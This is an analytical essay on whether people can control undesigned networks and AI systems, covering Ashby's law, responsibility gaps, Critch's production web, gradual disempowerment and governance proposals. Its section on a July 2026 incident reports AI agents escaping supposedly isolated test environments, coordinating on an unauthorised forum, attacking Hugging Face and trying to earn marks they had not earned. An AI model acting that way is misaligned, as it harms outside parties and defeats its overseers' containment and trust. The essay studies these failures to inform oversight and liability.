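In 1997 Dyson left open what would emerge from the network, but by 2019 he thought people were already losing control of it. In *Childhood's End*, his New Year's essay for Edge that year, he wrote that programmers once controlled machines because they wrote the instructions the machines followed. In his account, machines then began supplying instructions to other machines, and it became hard to find anyone "who has their hands on the wheel". Whether this is a loss of control depends on what control requires, since people have often controlled things they did not design and only partly understood.

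### Dyson's later statements

Dyson's examples are systems that began as descriptions of the world. A company builds a live map of road traffic by giving drivers the map in return for data on their speed and location. Once enough drivers follow the map, it changes the traffic it records. Dyson argued that a search engine likewise starts by mapping what people mean and eventually shapes it. He concluded that "no one is at the controls".

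Other parts of the essay contradict this. Dyson wrote that a few people and companies had become rich and powerful by spreading such code, and that "new gatekeepers" rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. A gatekeeper, such as the company that runs a navigation app, is in control.

Later that year, in a talk called *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (2019), Dyson said he had no interest in "domesticated AI", the kind that companies sell. As a naturalist, he wanted to know about AI that evolves in the wild, but he gave no clear example of it. He suggested that a truly intelligent machine would be intelligent enough not to reveal its intelligence, and said he had faith that such AI existed. No observation could count against this belief, because we would expect to find nothing if such AI were hiding.

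Dyson had also stopped looking for intelligence in digital code, the subject of much of his book. A digital computer works in separate steps on ones and zeros, while an analog computer works with quantities that vary continuously. *The Third Law* (2019), an essay in the collection *Possible Minds*, illustrates the difference with two ways of finding the middle of a road. The digital way is to measure the width and halve the number, and the analog way is to stretch a string across the road and fold it in two. He thought that large networks increasingly work like the string, because they depend on how often signals pass between their parts, not on the individual bits.

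The scientists at Dyson's talk were unconvinced. Hillis called the choice between analog and digital an engineering question about how to deal with noise, and Dyson admitted that he was "definitely making too much of it". The physicist Seth Lloyd pointed out that Claude Shannon had settled the matter in the 1940s by showing that a noisy analog channel can carry only a limited amount of information. For example, a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry at most 3,000 × log₂(1 + 1,000), or about 30,000 bits a second.

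Dyson's point about control holds even without the analog theory. He said that nobody can change how such systems behave by altering a bit in a program, because no program contains the behaviour. This is largely true of language models, although they run on digital chips. An engineer who wants a model to stop giving a certain kind of answer cannot find a line of code that produces it. She has to retrain the model, filter its answers or withdraw it. These methods are cruder than editing a program, but they still give the company control.

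### Understanding and control

Dyson's "third law" is that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently, and any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. He had already called this a paradox in his book *Turing's Cathedral*, in a passage quoted on Goodreads' *Turing's Cathedral Quotes*. He added that people can build something without understanding it, so their ignorance does not protect them from intelligent machines. He also called provably good AI a myth and said our relationship with true AI would always be "a matter of faith, not proof".

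Like von Neumann's complexity conjecture, the maxim is plausible only for complete accounts of a system, and people can control a system without one. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Scientists still do not fully know how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, yet an anaesthetist can put a patient to sleep and wake him up safely. She knows roughly what each dose does, watches his breathing and blood pressure, and adjusts the dose when they change.

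Acting on partial understanding can also do serious harm. In the late 1950s, doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women as a sedative, and it caused severe defects in thousands of babies. Researchers learned from such disasters to test drugs on many similar patients, giving the drug to only some of them. There is only one Internet, so nobody can compare it with an unchanged copy. Engineers can still test parts of it and compare networks that have adopted a change with those that have not. Such tests provide evidence, which Dyson omits when he presents a choice between faith and proof.

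### Four needs

Control of any large system requires four things:

- seeing what is happening
- knowing what to change
- having a means to change it
- having someone who is obliged to act.

The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 shows that people can have some control over a system that nobody designed as a whole, even before they can explain its behaviour. Within minutes, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down sharply, and the Dow Jones index was at one point about 9 per cent below its opening level. Nobody had designed the trading programs to work together, but an automatic rule at a Chicago exchange stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Regulators introduced new automatic pauses for individual shares in June, long before they finished their explanation of the crash, which they published almost five months after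 it happened.

| Need | The market in 2010 | A network without a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what is happening | Prices were public | Each operator sees mainly its own part |
| Knowing what to change | A pause helped before anyone could explain the crash | The cause may lie in how separately owned parts interact |
| A means to change it | The exchange could stop trading | Nobody can reach every machine |
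| Someone obliged to act | Exchanges and regulators had legal duties | Operators have duties for their own parts, if any |

In an undesigned network, the first three needs are usually met at least in part. Researchers can estimate traffic and infections from samples and try a remedy in one place before recommending it elsewhere. Large operators can each change a substantial share of the machines. It is harder to make up for having no one obliged to act for the whole network, because an operator can see a problem, know the remedy and still leave it to others.

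### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A controller may also have too few ways to respond. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control in animals and machines, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out the minimum number it needs. He called this result the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities.

Ashby describes a game in which a disturbance occurs, the controller chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome. He assumes that the same response never gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Here is a small example:

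| Disturbance | Outcome of response X | Outcome of response Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |

A controller who always chooses X gets four different outcomes. If he alternates between X and Y, he gets only a and c. He cannot reduce the outcomes to one. He has only two responses for four disturbances, so he must use at least one response twice, and that response gives a different outcome for each disturbance.

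If there are r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c outcomes remain. A controller who meets 100 disturbances with 20 responses therefore cannot reduce the number of outcomes below 100/20 = 5. If he used each response for no more than four disturbances, he would cover only 80, so he must use at least one response for five or more, and each of those disturbances will lead to a different outcome. He would need 100 responses to hold the outcome constant.

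Dyson states Ashby's law more strongly, saying that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. Ashby's result concerns the number of disturbances and responses, not complexity, and it assumes that a given response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that the strong version does not hold in general, because some systems absorb disturbances without any response. If each response gave the same outcome for five disturbances at a time, 20 responses could hold 100 disturbances to a single outcome. The site gives the example of a bacterium, which can only vary how much it moves, yet finds food and escapes poisons of many kinds.

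The five remaining outcomes may also all be acceptable. A heating engineer does not need to keep a room at exactly 20 degrees if the people in it are comfortable anywhere between 18 and 22. Ashby did not think control required complete knowledge. According to Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he discussed systems so large that people must regulate them without knowing them completely.

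Ashby applied the law to Hitler, who was said to have total control over Germany. By this law, Hitler's power to regulate the country amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though Ashby admitted that only the future could test this. A dictator works through thousands of officials, who have many more responses between them than he has alone. Five organisations with 20 different responses each could between them meet 100 disturbances. Dividing the work this way suits a network better than central command does, provided that each problem reaches an organisation able and willing to deal with it.

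### Many hands and responsibility gaps

When many organisations share control, it is harder to say who is to blame for a failure. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for it.

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. A programmer had made mistakes in the software. The manufacturer had removed the mechanical safety locks that protected patients on earlier models, and at first insisted that an overdose was impossible. Hospital staff had grown used to unclear error messages and carried on treating patients. The programmer, the manufacturer and the staff could each blame someone else, though several of them were at fault.

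In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. If a machine keeps learning after it is sold, its maker and owner may both be unable to do so. It may then cause harm that is nobody's fault.

The law already deals with some gaps of this kind. In many countries the owner of a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, even if he locked the cage carefully and could not have predicted its escape, because he chose to keep a dangerous animal. Legislators could treat the makers and users of unpredictable software in the same way. This would compensate victims and give companies a reason to be careful, though it would not establish that they were morally to blame. Cases with many contributors are harder, because a court has to decide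 which of them should pay.

### Critch's agent-agnostic processes

Finding the people responsible may not stop the harm if others would take their place. The AI researcher Andrew Critch made this argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it tends to continue no matter which people, companies or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The person in front may change, and someone who wanders off will catch up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to leave.

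Critch illustrates the danger with an imaginary "production web":

1. Companies buy software that automates management. Those that don't buy it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, because they work faster than companies run by people.
3. Regulators cannot keep up, and cheap goods make it hard to argue in court that anyone has suffered harm.
4. People realise that the companies no longer serve them, but by then they depend on the companies to survive.
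5. The companies use up resources, such as farmland and drinking water, that people need and machines do not.

Critch then changes the details so that in one version companies automate engineering before management, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of losing their business to digital currencies. The ending stays the same because competition favours faster production, whoever provides it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, commented as tkgilbert that such outcomes make more sense in terms of roles, like producer and consumer, than particular firms.

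Shutting down or correcting one AI system may therefore achieve little. Critch recommends doing this work but also reducing the competitive pressure itself. Governments did so in 1987, when they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the production of CFCs, ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. A manufacturer that stopped alone would have lost customers to its rivals, but a common limit applied to those rivals too.

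The production web is a story, and it supports Critch's conclusion only if each step is likely. The fourth step is the most doubtful. A fully automated company could still have shareholders, and if its software served them, it would not use up their drinking water. Critch answers that each company's actual objective would be a huge set of trained numbers that nobody could read. The outcome would then depend partly on flaws in individual systems, the kind of explanation he wanted to look beyond.

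### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues tried to show that people could lose control of society even if no machine seized power. Governments and companies have to pay some attention to people because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did the work better, institutions would have less reason to serve people. Losing influence in one area would also weaken people in the others. For instance, a state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to them, and AI could make it harder for them to organise.

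*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as an unintended risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. It places most of the remedies late in the process, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions the economic step. People would lose their wages but still own the companies and machines, so the income would still go to humans. Governments could also tax AI systems if those systems ever earned their own money. The reply predicts extreme inequality rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

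A simple calculation shows how large this inequality could be. Suppose that of every 100 units of income, people earn 60 by working and share them equally. The other 40 come from capital, and a tenth of the population owns nine tenths of it. That tenth receives 6 units in wages and 36 from capital, or 42 in total. If machines did all the work and the whole 100 came from capital, the same tenth would receive 90. Everyone else's share would fall from 58 to 10, so total income would have to grow almost sixfold to leave them as well off as before.

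The reply's author also doubts that the people at the top would let themselves lose control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so only a few dozen people would have to coordinate, and they would have AI advisers to warn them. The author guesses that if researchers could reliably make AI do what people intend, a future in which everyone lost power would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI. The author adds that a slow process would leave time to understand the problem and respond.

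A reply in the comments, *Also very rough response*, says the argument doesn't require misaligned AI, if "aligned" just means that a system does roughly what its developer wants. It also doubts that people could keep their share of a changing economy just by owning a bit of everything. Defenders of the paper add that AI mostly serves organisations, and that organisations serve people less faithfully than they seem to. So a company's software could do exactly what the company wants and still work against the public.

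The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people who lose jobs or influence would notice, form movements, and demand new laws. He thinks that conflict could begin even before the technology arrives, because people act on what they expect. His objection is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it does not show that the resistance would succeed, and his argument allows for sudden and harmful upheavals.

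Both sides accept that ordinary people could lose much of their influence without anyone planning it. They disagree about whether the owners and rulers would lose theirs too. That question may matter less to most people than whether they can act while governments and companies still need them.

### Where people can intervene

A network without a centre still runs on hardware that someone owns, and the machines that can run large AI systems are expensive, bulky and few. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that governments can regulate computing hardware more easily than data or algorithms, because they can detect it, count it and keep it from particular users, and because only a few companies make the most advanced kinds.

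| Point | Who can act | What they can do | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chipmakers and governments | Refuse sales or restrict exports | Smuggled chips and those already sold |
| Data centres | Owners, inspectors and power companies | Inspect the site or shut it down | Work spread over many small sites |
| Cloud firms | The firms that rent out computers | Check customers and close accounts | Customers with their own machines |
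| Names and routes | Domain registries, network operators and courts | Remove an address or stop its traffic | Programs that switch to another address |
| Liability | Courts and legislatures | Make companies pay for harm | Anonymous, foreign or bankrupt defendants |

Controlling a network's names and routes can have large effects. In January 2011, during mass protests, the Egyptian government ordered the country's few large Internet providers to stop their service, and most of Egypt was offline for about five days. In May 2017, a harmful program called WannaCry spread to computers in some 150 countries. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that it tried to contact a web address that did not exist. He registered the address to study the program and found that this had stopped most of its spread.

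Hutchins was lucky that the program's creators had included an off switch. Egypt's government could shut down internet access without such luck, but it used that power against its own citizens. The problem with Hobbes's sovereign therefore applies to networks too, since anyone able to shut down a dangerous system may also be able to silence critics.

These controls work best on large systems. Training a leading AI model takes many advanced chips running for months, whereas people can run a small model on a laptop. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

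### The Morris worm

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that no one, including him, could turn off as it spread. He did not mean it to damage computers, and he designed it to stop if it found another copy on the same machine. But he worried that administrators would fake a copy to keep the worm out, so he programmed it to keep running one time in seven even when it detected one. That was far too often, and copies accumulated until the machines became extremely slow. A common but rough estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the Internet.

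When Morris saw what was happening, a friend posted an anonymous warning for him with advice on how to stop the worm, but the network was so disrupted that most people got it too late. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities analyzed the worm and sent out fixes within about a day. Some administrators had disconnected their computers to protect them, which also cut them off from the fixes.

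Nobody was in charge, but people who had not planned to work together largely met the four needs. They could see their own machines slowing down, they shared what they learned, and they could repair the computers they looked after. Obligation was the need met least well, because much of the work fell to volunteers. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency set up a permanent team, now called the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports and coordinate the response to such emergencies. Other countries and companies later formed similar teams.

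In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under a federal law against computer fraud and abuse, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that he had not intended any damage. The appeal court ruled in 1991 that the prosecution only had to prove he had intended to enter the computers without permission. The courts therefore held him responsible for a result he had neither wanted nor foreseen, which is the situation that worried Matthias.

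### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Unlike the worm's copies, which followed one man's program, AI agents made their own plans in an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find weaknesses in computer systems, and had placed them in separate, supposedly isolated environments. The agents found a way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. It reports that the agents coordinated for several days to try to get marks they hadn't earned in the test.

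According to a Spanish repost of METR's August report, *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a forum that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. The three investigators who found this spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

These events support part of Dyson's account. Nobody told the agents to form a group, and their cooperation arose from contact between them. The events also fit Critch's description of a process that does not depend on particular members. An excerpt in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and declined to join. The attack went ahead without it. But OpenAI had trained the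 agents, given them their task and paid for the computers they ran on, so this was hardly a case of AI evolving on its own.

OpenAI's first failure of control was not seeing what was happening. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If the agents had belonged to hundreds of different owners, finding the source could have taken much longer.

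Once OpenAI knew about the attack, it had the means and the duty to act. It moved to contain the agents. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. No one could have paused the Morris worm in this way. But the pause could not undo the attack, and OpenAI decided for itself how long it should last.

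OpenAI also influenced what outsiders could find out. One commenter on LessWrong criticised the company for setting very restrictive terms for the investigators. He wanted them to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and suggested that the law should require it after serious incidents. An independent board can use one airline's accident to warn every airline that flies the same aircraft. Companies whose agents run on similar models may need such warnings too, because those agents are likely to share weaknesses.

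### Proposals for groups of agents

Governing agents is harder when they belong to different organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

| Situation | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | An insurer's agents process its claims | The organisation alone |
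| Several organisations share rules | Companies' agents trade in a common marketplace | Members acting under the agreed rules |
| Open environments | Agents meet strangers on the public Internet | No central authority |

The July agents started in the first situation, and their attack took them beyond it. Reid and colleagues warn that controls used successfully inside one organisation do not carry over to others, because each company can change only its own agents. They point to some risks that no existing body is in a position to deal with, and they list standards for identifying agents among what is still missing.

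*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes a way to supply these. An agent could carry an identifier that links it to a person or company. A website could then refuse unidentified agents, and a victim could find out whom to sue. It also suggests ways to report incidents and to reverse an agent's actions, as a bank can cancel a mistaken payment.

Identifiers mainly help people see what happens and find someone obliged to act. They would not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI's agents were not supposed to reach outside systems at all. They also create a privacy risk if every action by a person's agent can be traced to that person. A system could reduce this risk by hiding the owner's name from websites and revealing it only to a court.

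Tomašev and colleagues, who warned that general intelligence might emerge from a network of agents, propose letting agents trade in controlled markets that are partly or wholly cut off from the rest of the economy. A market's operator could keep records, track each agent's reputation and set prices that discourage harmful behaviour. It could also stop all trading when something went wrong, as the Chicago exchange did in 2010. Somebody would then be in charge of a designed marketplace within the undesigned network. It would be difficult to persuade companies to use this marketplace if they could make more money outside it.

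Shared liability could give them a reason. A European Union directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product. If several companies are liable for the same damage under the directive, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them without having to work out how much each one contributed. The company that pays can then try to recover part of the money from the others.

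The victim must still show that the companies she sues are liable, which may be impossible when harm comes from thousands of similar agents. The Supreme Court of California faced a comparable problem in 1980. Women had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, but could not tell which of about 200 companies had made the pills. The court let them claim damages from the major manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. Under that rule, a company that supplied 30 per cent of the agents involved in an incident would pay 30 per cent of the damages.

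The rule worked for DES because every manufacturer sold essentially the same drug. Agents differ, so a careful company might have to pay as much as a careless one of the same size. Courts could adjust the shares if companies kept reliable records of what their agents did, or charge more to those that kept none.
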